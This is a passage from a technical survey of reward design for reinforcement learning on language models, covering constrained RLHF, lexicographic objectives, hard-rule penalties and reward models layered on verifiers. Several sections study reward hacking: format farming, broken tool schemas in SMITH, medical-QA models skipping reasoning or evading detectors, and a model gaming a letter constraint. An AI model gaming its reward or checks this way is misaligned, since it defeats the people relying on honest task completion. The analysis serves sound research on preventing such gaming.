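A reward that ranks every pass above every failure can still favour a policy that passes less often. Suppose a failure earns 0, a pass earns 1, and a pass with good style earns 1.1, which comfortably satisfies the dominance condition. Policy A passes 90% of the time and never shows good style, so it earns 0.90 on average. Policy B passes 85% of the time, always with good style, so it earns 0.85 × 1.1 = 0.935. Training for the highest expected reward favours B, even though B fails 1.5 times as often as A. If its passes always had good style, B would win at any pass rate above about 81.8% (0.90 / 1.1). A lexicographic objective that puts pass rate first would choose A.

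The reward ranks every pair of responses correctly here. The reversal comes from averaging. B gains 0.1 on 85% of its responses, which raises its average by 0.085, and loses 1 on an extra 5%, which lowers it by only 0.05.

A policy that could freely pick the best response to each prompt would not have to trade correctness for a bonus, because under the dominance condition the best response is correct whenever a correct one exists. A real policy often cannot predict which of its attempts will pass, and a change that improves style on one prompt can affect its reasoning on others. If shorter reasoning earns a bonus but leads to more mistakes, the policy cannot earn the bonus without making some of those mistakes.

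The size of the bonus limits the damage. Let *p*\* be the highest pass rate that any available policy can reach, and let *p* be the pass rate of the policy with the highest expected reward. With a gate that pays 1 for a pass and a bonus between 0 and *b*, the policy that passes most often earns at least *p*\*, and the reward-maximising policy earns at most *p*(1 + *b*). It follows that

$$p\;\ge\;\frac{p^*}{1+b}$$

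The same reasoning for a weighted sum gives

$$p\;\ge\;p^*-\frac{R}{g}$$

A gated bonus of 0.1 can therefore reduce the number of passes by up to about 9% of what is achievable, and an ungated one can lower the pass rate by up to ten percentage points. A smaller bonus reduces the possible loss, but with any bonus above zero, the policy may still give up some passes to earn it. These bounds assume that training finds the best available policy, so a real run may lose more passes.

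A KL penalty loosens the link between rank and behaviour further. One of the proofs in SPA uses the ideal policy under such a penalty, for which

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

where β is the strength of the penalty. If an accepted response earns 1 more than a rejected one and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds in its favour by about 22,000. With β at 1, it multiplies them by only 2.7, and a rejected response that the reference model strongly preferred would remain the more likely one.

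### Constraining the average

Constrained training sets a limit for the policy's average and leaves the weight to the algorithm. *Safe RLHF* (2023) introduced the best-known version for language models. It trains a reward model on judgements of which response is more helpful and a separate cost model on judgements of which is more harmful. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the problem is

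$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le d$$

where *c* is the cost and *d* is the limit. To solve it, the algorithm combines both quantities into a single expression with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as an adjustable price on cost:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\lambda\,(c(x,y)-d)\big]$$

Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that handle images as well as text, gives the adjustment as

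$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

Here α is a step size and *J*_C is the average cost relative to the limit. Both methods estimate *J*_C with a moving average of recent scores. The logarithm keeps the multiplier positive.

A limit on average cost permits individual breaches. Suppose a prompt has a safe answer with a reward of 1 and no cost, and a harmful answer with a reward of 3 and a cost of 1. With a limit of 0.1, the best policy gives the harmful answer 10% of the time and earns an average reward of 1.2. The average also covers all prompts, so low costs on harmless questions can offset high costs on dangerous ones.

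At the multiplier that enforces this limit, λ = 2, both answers are worth 1, so a policy trained with that multiplier fixed could mix them in any proportion without changing its reward. A KL penalty removes the tie. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* that, with such a penalty, the constrained problem has the same solution as training on one weighted sum with the right multiplier, provided that some policy stays strictly within the limit. They estimate that multiplier from scores of responses the reference model has already generated, then train once. This avoids the alternating updates, which take a lot of compute and do not always converge.

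Their result also means that the trained policy ranks single responses by a weighted sum, so a harmful response with a high enough reward can still outrank a harmless one. The constraint controls the average cost, which a gate does not, but it lacks the gate's protection for each response.

### Testing whether the limit holds

Safe RLHF aims for the limit without checking statistically that the finished model meets it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add such a check. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts before training. It trains against a stricter version of the constraint, which adds a margin for uncertainty to the average cost, and then scores the finished model's responses to the reserved prompts. The model passes if

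$$\bar c+t\,\frac{\sigma_c}{\sqrt m}\;\le\;d$$

where *c̄* and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the *m* costs, and *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution at the chosen confidence level. If the model fails, the algorithm returns no model. With 4,000 reserved prompts, a mean cost of −0.2, a standard deviation of 5 and 90% confidence, the left-hand side is about −0.10, so the model would pass a limit of 0.

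The algorithm is guaranteed to return a model with an average cost above the limit at most 10% of the time, or at whatever error rate the developer sets. The guarantee assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users send the same mix of prompts as the test. It covers only the harm that the cost model detects.

Chittepu and colleagues repeated the procedure 30 times with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a permitted error rate of 10%. None of the 30 models exceeded the limit. Assuming the trials were independent, this result would be unlikely if the true failure rate were above about 9.5%, so it only just supports the 10% claim. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment never showed the test rejecting an unsafe model.

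In a separate comparison, HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF were each used to train one three-billion-parameter model at each of five limits. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF more helpful than Safe RLHF 55% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time. It judged HC-RLHF more harmless 46% of the time and less harmless 29% of the time. HC-RLHF's stricter constraint would be expected to make it more harmless, but with one trained model per setting, some of these differences may be due to chance.

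A test of the mean cost cannot rule out individual breaches. In the comparisons with Safe RLHF, the cost model still classed between 1% and 3% of HC-RLHF's responses as unsafe, depending on the model and on which method had the higher reward. A follow-up called RAD, summarised in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), constrains the distribution of costs instead of only its mean, which could give more control over rare, severe cases.

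### Lexicographic reinforcement learning

A lexicographic objective removes the trade between goals. Write *J*ᵢ(π) for the expected total of reward *i* under policy π, with the most important reward first. The objective narrows the set of policies one reward at a time:

$$\Pi_0=\text{all policies},\qquad \Pi_i=\{\pi\in\Pi_{i-1}: J_i(\pi)\text{ is as high as any policy in }\Pi_{i-1}\text{ can make it}\}$$

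If the top reward is the pass rate and the next is style, style matters only among policies with the highest achievable pass rate.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives two families of algorithms for ranking one reward above another. One family estimates how much of each reward an action in a given situation will eventually earn. It keeps the actions whose estimate for the highest-priority reward is within a small tolerance of the best, then filters those by the next reward, and so on. If three actions have estimates of 10, 9.99 and 7 for the highest-priority reward and the tolerance is 0.05, the algorithm drops the third and uses the next reward to choose between the other two.

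Their convergence theorem for this algorithm has five conditions:

- There are finitely many situations and actions.
- All rewards have fixed limits.
- Future rewards count for less the later they arrive, or else every run eventually ends.
- The size of the learning steps shrinks at a suitable rate, and the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often.
- The tolerance is above zero but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions.

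These conditions rule out a direct application to language models. A limit on length makes the number of possible partial responses finite, but training can visit only a minute fraction of them. The last condition requires knowing the smallest gap, as the lemma in SPA does, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that one usually cannot know it in advance. They prove a weaker result that holds for any tolerance τ. In the limit, the loss on each of the top two rewards is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for each future step. With τ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, this bound is 1.

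The other family adjusts the policy's parameters directly, as language-model training does. It maximises the top reward, records the level reached, and then maximises the next reward while a Lagrange multiplier keeps the top one close to that level. The stages run at the same time but at different speeds. This amounts to constrained training in which the algorithm finds the limit itself, so the designer does not need to know beforehand how safe a policy can be. In general, the algorithm is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum, which may be much worse than the best policy.

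In experiments by Skalse and colleagues on small simulated tasks, lexicographic algorithms generally compared well with constrained ones, but two results show the drawbacks of a strict order. In a grid with unsafe squares, the value-based version was the safest method but never earned any reward for reaching the goal. In a traffic simulation, no method reduced collisions below the level of a random driver, yet the lexicographic algorithms still learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. That is a doubtful benefit when the unmet goal is safety, since it may be better for a system that cannot learn to be safe not to act at all.

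### The assumption behind a strict order

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains which preferences require a lexicographic objective. In standard utility theory, a single number can represent an agent's preferences if they satisfy four axioms. One of these is continuity, which means that when three options are ranked best, middle and worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Hausner proved in 1954 that without continuity, the remaining axioms lead to a list of numbers compared in lexicographic order.

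Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom they call Safety First, under which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. They prove that two numbers are then enough to rank gambles, the probability of avoiding that outcome and the expected value if it does not occur. No finite penalty can express this preference. If the penalty for a catastrophe is 1,000,000 and some extra benefit is worth 1, a reward-maximising agent will accept the benefit whenever it adds less than a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe.

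It is debatable whether anyone should want such a preference, because an agent that follows it would give up any amount of usefulness to reduce a risk from two in a billion to one in a billion. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals that permit no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice. The preference is also hard to apply to noisy measurements. On 1,000 independent test problems, a pass rate near 90% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so two policies rarely tie in a meaningful sense. Noise in the pass rate would therefore settle nearly every comparison, and style would almost never count, unless the designer set a tolerance within which pass rates are treated as equal, which again means accepting some loss on the main goal.

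Lexicographic objectives have a technical advantage over constraints. Under standard conditions, one policy that never randomises is optimal from every starting point, which for a language model is a prompt. The best constrained policy may have to randomise, as in the example with the 10% share of harmful answers, and may change with the mix of prompts. The two approaches agree when the limit is zero risk and some policy can achieve it.

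### Uses on language models

Few published methods for language models pursue a lexicographic objective over policies. Huang, Wang and Zhang found no directly comparable baselines for their method, and SPA and EvoIdeator rank single responses rather than policies.

Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, use the order of the goals to choose which specialist model teaches the main model on each response. They first train separate specialists for goals such as correct reasoning and conciseness. The main model, with about 30 billion parameters, then writes responses to mathematics problems, and the method checks each response against the goals in order. If the answer is wrong, the main model learns to imitate the correctness specialist's word-by-word probabilities on that response. It learns from the conciseness specialist only if the response has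 passed every earlier check. The main model can therefore learn even from a group of entirely wrong answers, which would provide no signal in GRPO with a gate.

A lower-ranked specialist may still push the model away from what a higher-ranked one would teach, so the method compares their corrections at each token and removes the part of the lower-ranked correction that opposes the higher-ranked one. With four specialists, the main model retained about 90% of the specialists' gains in accuracy and in the correctness of its reasoning, while the best competing method retained about 57%. With two specialists, it retained all of the gain in accuracy and 46.9% of the gain in conciseness. Assigning specialists at random worked less well, which suggests that the order contributed. Jang and colleagues describe the method as a local heuristic and do not claim that it finds a lexicographically optimal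 policy.

### What each construction guarantees

The entries for policies assume that training finds the optimum. The limits on lost passes use the symbols defined above.

| Construction | Between single responses | Between policies |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with *R* < *g* | Every accepted response outranks every rejected one. Lower signals rank the rejected ones. | The pass rate is at most *R*/*g* below the best achievable. |
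| Weighted sum with *R* ≥ *g* | No guarantee. | No useful limit on lost passes. |
| Gate with bonuses from 0 to *b* and 1 for a pass | Every accepted response outranks every rejected one. All rejected responses tie. | The pass rate is at least 1/(1 + *b*) of the best achievable. |
| Bands of equal width *w*, with 1 between their lower ends | Every accepted response outranks every rejected one. Lower signals rank the rejected ones. | The pass rate is at most *w* below the best achievable. |
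| Constraint with a Lagrange multiplier | No guarantee. A high reward can offset a high cost. | Average cost stays within the limit if some policy can meet it. |
| Constraint with HC-RLHF's safety test | No guarantee. | A returned model meets the limit on average cost with the chosen confidence, under the test's assumptions. |
| Lexicographic objective | No guarantee for each response, because the objective ranks averages. | No loss on a higher goal for any gain on a lower one, apart from the chosen tolerance. |

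## What should happen when a response breaks a hard rule?

A response that breaks a hard rule loses any other reward it would have earned. The designer can then give it zero reward or a fixed penalty, end the attempt early, or exclude the response from the update. Because GRPO scores each response relative to its group, this choice also affects the training signal for responses that followed the rule.

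### What the policy learns from each treatment

Take a group of eight responses. Two are correct, four are wrong but keep the rule, and two break it. The verifier pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The GRPO formula gives these advantages (the last column uses only the six remaining responses):

| Response | Breach earns 0 | Breach earns −2 | Breach left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.73 | +1.15 | +1.41 |
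| Wrong, rule kept | −0.58 | +0.23 | −0.71 |
| Rule broken | −0.58 | −1.61 | no update |

Giving zero reward to a response that breaks a hard rule treats the breach the same as a wrong answer. That is reasonable for a rule that only makes the answer readable to the verifier, but too lenient for a rule against something harmful, because breaking the rule doesn't lower the reward for a response that would have been wrong anyway.

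A fixed penalty ranks a response that breaks the rule below any wrong answer that follows it. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025), which trains models for goal-directed social interaction, replaces all other reward with −2 when a response departs from the required structure. A valid response earns between 0 and 1. The table shows that so large a penalty gives wrong answers that follow the rule a positive advantage and shrinks the advantage gap between correct and wrong answers from 2.31 to 0.92. With an enormous penalty, both would have an advantage near +0.58. The problem fades as breaches become rare, since the penalty has no effect on a group in which every response complies.

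Some penalties are too small to count as hard rules. *MAGE* (2026) gives a language agent a reward of 10 for success and −10 for failure, and subtracts 0.5 for invalid actions. A success with one such penalty is still worth 9.5, so the penalty works as a shaping term. A penalty this small suits mistakes the agent can recover from.

If a single answer was going to earn zero anyway, ending the attempt early doesn't change its reward and only saves the computation of running tests or a judge. In a task with many actions, however, ending early also removes the agent's later rewards, which may be negative, so the agent can benefit from breaking a rule. Suppose a designer used MAGE's amounts but ended the episode, with no win or loss recorded, at the first invalid action. Breaking the rule would then earn −0.5. An agent with a probability *p* of winning expects 20*p* − 10 from playing on, so it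 would do better to break the rule whenever its chance of winning was below 47.5%. To prevent this, the reward for ending early has to be no higher than the worst result of a completed attempt.

If a response breaks a hard rule, leaving it out of the update gives the policy no direct training signal about the breach. This is sensible when the policy did not cause the breach, for instance when the machine running the tests crashed. But training still discourages wrong answers, so breaches become more likely relative to wrong answers. If the policy can cause a breach, it can learn to do so to avoid being marked wrong.

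### When nearly every response breaks the rule

None of these treatments helps if all eight responses break the rule. If they all earn the same reward, whether 0 or −2, their advantages are zero, and omitting them leaves no responses to learn from. If each response independently has a 90% chance of breaking the rule, all eight break it about 43% of the time. If the chance is 99%, all eight break it about 92% of the time.

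A single compliant response may not be enough to produce an update either. If a breach and a wrong answer both earn zero, that response must also be correct. If 1% of responses comply and a tenth of those are correct, fewer than one group in a hundred would produce an update.

Developers can avoid this by teaching the format through worked examples before reinforcement learning, or by starting with a loose rule and tightening it, as ThinkPrune does with its token limit. They can also give a small reward for compliance alone, so that one well-formed wrong answer scores higher than seven malformed ones. *Magistral* (2025), the report on the first reasoning model from the French company Mistral, describes such a reward.

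### Magistral's reward

Magistral trains on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. A response must contain exactly one marked section of reasoning. A mathematical answer must also appear in a box, and a program must appear in a labelled code block.

| Check | Reward |
|---|---|
| Format | 0.1 if correct. Otherwise the total is 0 and grading stops. |
| Correctness | 0.9 for the right answer, or for a program that passes every test it runs |
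| Length | 0 up to a threshold, then a penalty that grows steadily to −0.1 at the maximum length |
| Language | 0.1 if a classifier finds the same language in the problem, the reasoning and the answer |

If a response fails the format check, the later reward layers are not scored. A response with the right answer outside the required box never reaches the verifier and cannot earn the language bonus. For code, stopping early also avoids compiling the program and running 20 tests.

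A correct, well-formed response receives a total reward between 0.9 and 1.1, and a wrong, well-formed one receives between 0 and 0.2, which satisfies the dominance condition by a wide margin. The order is less strict at the bottom, where a well-formed wrong answer that reaches the maximum length and mixes languages receives 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, the same as a response with no usable format.

The small format reward matters most when no answer in the group is correct, and its influence depends on how the algorithm scales rewards. Mistral subtracts the group mean, then rescales across a larger batch instead of dividing by the group's standard deviation. Leaving aside the length and language terms, one well-formed wrong answer among seven malformed ones scores 0.0875 above its group's mean. One correct answer among seven well-formed wrong ones scores 0.7875 above, nine times as much. Standard GRPO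 would give both an advantage of +2.65. Mistral compared scaling by group, scaling by batch and no scaling, and found no significant difference in test results, so the distinction may matter little once most responses comply.

The researchers also tried softening the correctness check by rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed. With a 24-billion-parameter model and 250 training steps, this discarded a third as much data because every response in a group scored the same. But accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, was 2% lower. They suggest that partial credit may wrongly favour incorrect programs. The difference is small and comes from a single comparison, but it shows that having more groups with a usable signal need not produce a better model.

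Reinforcement learning with this reward stack raised the larger Magistral model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, from 26.8% to 73.6%. Mistral's published ablations vary the training data, batch size and scaling, but not the amounts in the table, so they do not show how much the format rule contributed.

### Format farming

Paying for format creates a new way to earn reward without solving the problem. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, analyse rewards with three levels: α for a correct answer, β for a wrong answer in the right format, and γ for anything else, with α > β > γ. Let *P*_c be the policy's probability of answering a given prompt correctly, and *P*_f its probability of following the format, with correct answers included. In simplified notation, training moves the policy's reasoning in the direction

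$$(\alpha-\beta)\,P_c\,\nabla\log P_c\;+\;(\beta-\gamma)\,P_f\,\nabla\log P_f$$

The first term favours reasoning that leads to correct answers, and the second reasoning that leads to well-formed ones. Each is weighted by how often the policy already succeeds. With Magistral's main reward amounts (1, 0.1 and 0), if the policy solves a prompt half the time and formats its response correctly 60% of the time, correctness has a weight of 0.45 and format a weight of 0.06. If the policy solves the prompt only 1% of the time, the weight on correctness falls to 0.009, and the weight on format, still 0.06, is nearly seven times as large.

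These weights exaggerate the problem once nearly every response follows the format, because there is little left to learn about formatting and ∇log *P*_f is close to zero. The problem remains when better reasoning breaks the format more often. On a hard problem, for example, long reasoning might be correct 5% of the time but run out of room 40% of the time and never give a final answer, while a quick guess is correct 1% of the time and always well formed. If a correct answer earns 1, a well-formed wrong answer earns 0.1 and a missing answer earns 0, long reasoning earns 0.05 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.105 on average and guessing earns 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109. Training would therefore favour guessing, even though it solves the problem a fifth as often.

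Zhou and colleagues point out that making the reward for a wrong answer negative does not help by itself, since only the differences α − β and β − γ affect training. Rewards of 1, −0.5 and −1, for example, have differences of 1.5 and 0.5, a ratio of three to one. Magistral's ratio is nine to one, so the scheme with the negative reward puts relatively more weight on format than Magistral does.

Their proposed correction divides each part of the reward by its current success rate:

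$$R=\frac{\alpha-\beta}{P_c}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\;+\;\frac{\beta-\gamma}{P_f}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{well formed}]$$

Here **1**[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the algorithm estimates both rates from the sampled responses. The reward for correctness is 0.9 ÷ 0.125 = 7.2 if one response in eight is correct, and 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 if four are. The correction amounts to maximising (α − β) log *P*_c + (β − γ) log *P*_f, so the balance between correctness and format no longer depends on the prompt's difficulty. In the example above, long reasoning scores about −2.75 on this measure and guessing about −4.14, so training would now favour long reasoning.

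The correction is derived mathematically, and the paper's main experiments concern a different training method. It also helps little when correct answers are rare. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. The estimate of *P*_c is then zero, the correctness term disappears, and the policy can again learn only format from the group. When a group does contain a rare success, the larger reward also magnifies any verifier error. Setting β equal to γ removes the incentive for format farming, but it brings back the problem of a rule that the policy never learns to follow. A designer could reward format early in training and stop once most responses comply.

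### Partial credit for a broken rule: the SMITH case

A hard rule can also fail because another part of the reward contradicts it. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an apparent case from an early version of SMITH, a method that trains a four-billion-parameter model to write and use small software tools. Each tool has a Python function and a schema, which lists the function's name and parameters. A model using the tool sees only the schema, so the tool is useless if the schema names a function that the code does not contain.

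The reward for writing a tool was

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{eval}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{judge}}$$

The format term gave a reward of up to 1 for agreement between the schema and the code. The evaluation term was the share of test questions that a second model, the evaluator, answered correctly with the tool. A 30-billion-parameter judge model scored the tool's quality. If the schema named a function that didn't exist, a structural check gave zero and ended the attempt, while the judge's scoring rule only halved the score.

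The early steps looked healthy, and then the rule failures returned:

| Training step | Attempts that failed the check | Name mismatch | Parameter mismatch | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | 23.4% | 11.5% | 1.36 |
| 2 | 10.4% | 8.3% | 2.1% | 1.81 |
| 3 | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.03 |
| 4 | 9.4% | 5.2% | 3.6% | 2.04 |
| 5 | 2.6% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 2.12 |
| 6 | 23.9% | 13.5% | 10.4% | 1.64 |
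| 7 | 28.6% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 1.40 |

The first three steps show how quickly a policy can learn a rule that most of its responses already follow. At step 6, the model began writing several functions with plausible names, and the schema often referred to a function that did not exist.

Tam and colleagues blame the conflict between the check and the judge. A broken tool earned nothing for format or evaluation, but if its judge score was 0.4 after halving, it would still receive 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 in total. They call this a gradient leak, because the policy could earn reward for an attempt that the check had rejected.

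They fixed this by setting the judge's score to zero when the named function is absent. They also rewrote the judge's prompt, which had listed descriptive names and well-divided code as merits without mentioning that the named function had to exist. The new prompt tells the judge to check for the function first and includes two scored examples of faulty tools. More generally, they recommend using the structural check as a gate, so that the judge's score counts only when the check passes.

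That is good advice, but the leak probably does not explain what happened. A reward of 0.2 reinforces a broken tool only if the group's mean is below 0.2, and the mean across all attempts at step 5 was about 2.1. In a group of eight, the size used for the published model, a single attempt that earned 2.1 would put the mean above 0.26 even if the other seven earned nothing. The leak could therefore have reinforced broken tools only in groups where almost every attempt had failed, which should have been rare at a failure rate of 2.6%. In a typical group, it would have weakened the discouragement by about a tenth, leaving the broken tool 1.9 below the mean instead of 2.1.

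The account also contradicts itself. Tam and colleagues write that the system ended failed attempts before the judge scored them. If so, the judge never gave a broken tool partial credit, and changing that credit to zero would have made no difference.

They offer another mechanism that fits early termination better. The judge rewarded working tools that divided the code into several functions, and such tools also tended to pass more test questions. The step 5 update may have strengthened that style until the model could no longer reliably identify which function the schema should name. If so, the useful part of the fix would be the new prompt, which instructs the judge to mark down unnecessary wrapper functions and code in which the named function does not do the work. A gate on the judge's score would not have prevented the problem, because the judge was scoring tools that had passed.

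At about the same time, after step 5, the system replaced the evaluator with a copy of the model in training. Tam and colleagues found that tools which reached the evaluator did almost as well as before, getting 5.26 of 8 questions right, down from 5.44. The timing is stronger evidence against the new evaluator as the cause of the rise in failures. It first scored attempts at step 6, after the updated policy had written them, so its scores could not have caused the rise at that step, though they could have contributed at step 7. A technical fault while saving or loading the model would also fit the timing.

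All this evidence comes from seven steps of one run. In the logs, failures rose from 5 in 197 attempts at step 5 to 46 in 238 at step 6 (19.3%, slightly below the figure in the table), which is too large a rise to be sampling noise. But one unstable update could have caused it without any conflict between the rewards. Repeating the run from step 5 with only the judge's rule changed, and again with only its prompt changed, would help separate the explanations.

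The fix also doesn't fully meet the researchers' own standard that the judge should give zero for any fault the check gives zero. Of the 46 failures at step 6, 20 were parameter mismatches, and the corrected judge still gives those half credit. The published version of SMITH reduces the conflict by relaxing the rule. An attempt now ends with zero reward only if the system cannot extract both a function and a schema. If the two don't match, the attempt loses the format reward of 0.5 and half the judge's score. Removing the judge altogether would have reduced accuracy on unfamiliar types of problem, at least in the published version, where it was 78.3% with the judge and 67.8% without it.

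Tam and colleagues also recommend recording each kind of rule failure separately, with an alert if failures exceed 10%. At step 5, these measures looked as healthy as the mean reward, so they would not have predicted the collapse. They were useful at step 6, when they showed that the reward had fallen because more tools broke the rule, not because the working tools had become much worse.

### Penalties in medical question answering

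Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, use penalties against two ways of evading an instruction to reason before answering. A model may simply state its answer in the section reserved for reasoning, or it may put its reasoning outside that section. The reward for a multiple-choice medical question is

$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{answer}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{no reasoning}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structure}}$$

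The answer term is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The formula does not cover a correct answer in the wrong format. This is a serious gap because that is the case where a model would benefit from ignoring the format instruction.

A small language model detects missing reasoning by measuring how closely the reasoning section resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity score exceeds a threshold, the score is used as the penalty. The structural penalty is fixed and applies when too many words come before the reasoning section.

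These penalties leave the main reward largely intact. A correct answer with no reasoning earns at least 0.5 if the answer term counts its format as right, while a carefully reasoned wrong answer earns 0. The policy therefore still gains by guessing correctly without reasoning, though less than before.

The researchers trained two models, each with about three billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from MedQA, which is based on medical licensing exams. They tested the models on 200 more MedQA questions and 200 health questions from MMLU-Pro, a broader test. The hacking rate is the share of responses that triggered either detector.

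| Model and training | MedQA accuracy | MedQA hacking rate | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, original | 41% | 3% | 18% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2, fine-tuned without penalties | 41% | 11% | 20% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2, fine-tuned with penalties | 42% | 6% | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5, original | 10% | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| Qwen 2.5, fine-tuned without penalties | 34% | 23% | 19% | 45% |
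| Qwen 2.5, fine-tuned with penalties | 40% | 5% | 19% | 20% |

The penalties appear to have helped Qwen on both tests. Llama's hacking rate on MedQA fell from 11% to 6%, but that is a difference of about ten responses and could be chance. On MMLU-Pro, its hacking rate was slightly higher with the penalties.

The same detectors set the penalties and measured the hacking rate, so a lower rate may mean the model reasons properly or has learned to avoid the detectors. The study provides little evidence about missing reasoning, its main target. In a separate comparison using several detector thresholds, the overall violation rate was 13% without the penalties and 2% with them. Almost all of that came from text in the wrong place. Missing reasoning accounted for at most 1% of responses even without the penalties.

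A survey provides a check independent of the detectors. Fifteen people without clinical training each compared ten pairs of responses, one from the original Llama model and one from the version trained with penalties, and judged which followed the format better. They preferred the trained version 74 times and the original 25 times, and answered "both" or "neither" the other 51 times. On MedQA, however, the detectors had flagged the original model half as often as the trained one. Either the ten pairs were unrepresentative or the detectors miss part of what people mean by following the format. The survey also left out the version fine-tuned without penalties, so the preference may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the penalties.

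## How can a reward model refine a verifier's verdict without overturning it?

A reward model can rank responses that a verifier scores the same, but it is easier to fool than the verifier. Designers limit this risk by applying the reward model's score only among accepted responses, only within a narrow band around each verdict, only on prompts where every response fails, or only late in training.

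### Among accepted responses only

Verifiers for instruction following check conditions such as the number of sentences or the presence of a keyword, but not whether the response answers the request, so a reward model has much to add. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with such verifiers as the only reward. Its score rose from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, which tests constraints not seen in training, but fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to general requests. Accuracy on school mathematics barely changed. The researchers suggest adding a preference reward model to balance following constraints with answering the request well.

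*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme version of the problem, which arose while training a model for more than 200 internal applications at T-Tech. One prompt asked how many people in a sample of 250 probably had allergies, and required the first letters of the lines to spell "EXAMPLE". The model printed only those seven letters, one per line.

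Their solution pays a bonus or subtracts a penalty after the verifier has accepted a response:

$$R=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>\alpha\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le\alpha\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0\end{cases}$$

*V* is the verifier's reward, *S* is the reward model's score, and α is a threshold for that prompt. The best-performing threshold was the average score of eight responses that Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, gave to the same prompt. According to Tsymboi and colleagues, the earlier version by Pyatkin and colleagues used a fixed threshold. A separate threshold for each prompt makes sense because a score of 3 may be excellent on one prompt and poor on another.

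If *V* is always 0 or 1, an accepted response earns 2 or 0.5 and a rejected one earns 0, so the reward model cannot lift a rejected response above an accepted one. It still strongly influences training. In a group with one good accepted response, one poor accepted response and two rejected ones, the advantages are +1.68, −0.15, −0.76 and −0.76, so training slightly discourages the poor response even though it passed. A policy that passes only 30% of the time, always with good answers, earns 0.6 on average, while one that always passes with poor answers earns 0.5. Favoring the first policy seems right for the seven-letter answer, but the same preference applies when the reward model misjudges quality.

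The reward model can overturn the verifier's ranking when a prompt has several constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues add up the rewards for the separate constraints. If each constraint met adds 1 and the total serves as *V*, a response that meets two constraints and scores above the reward model's threshold receives 3, while one that meets three and scores below it receives 2.5. The reward model can change the total by 1.5, more than the reward for one constraint. If *V* is instead the fraction of constraints met, a response with *V* = 0.4 and a score below the threshold receives −0.1, less than a response that meets none.

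Tsymboi and colleagues compared several designs on an eight-billion-parameter model. They used a Russian version of IFEval, an older test of checkable instructions. The table gives the share of individual instructions each model followed under strict checking.

| Training | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 78.6% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 76.5% |
| DPO, which trains on preference pairs | 75.0% |
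| Verifier with a length penalty | 79.4% |
| Verifier with a penalty from a judge | 76.4% |
| Threshold from a reference answer | 79.1% |
| Threshold from the fine-tuned model's answers | 79.3% |
| Threshold from the stronger model's answers | 80.2% |

The stronger model's threshold did best, but it beat a simple length penalty by less than a percentage point. The comparison also lacks a run with the verifier alone, and it measures only compliance, so an empty response that met its constraints would have counted as a success.

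Results for the full-size, 32-billion-parameter model are more informative about quality. Training it on this reward raised its accuracy on the Russian IFEval from 78.7% to 82.7%. Its score rose from 92.5 to 94.9 on a judged test of general Russian requests, but fell from 66.0 to 64.3 on a test built from the company's own traffic. These changes are much smaller than the fall on AlpacaEval 2, although the models, languages and tests all differ.

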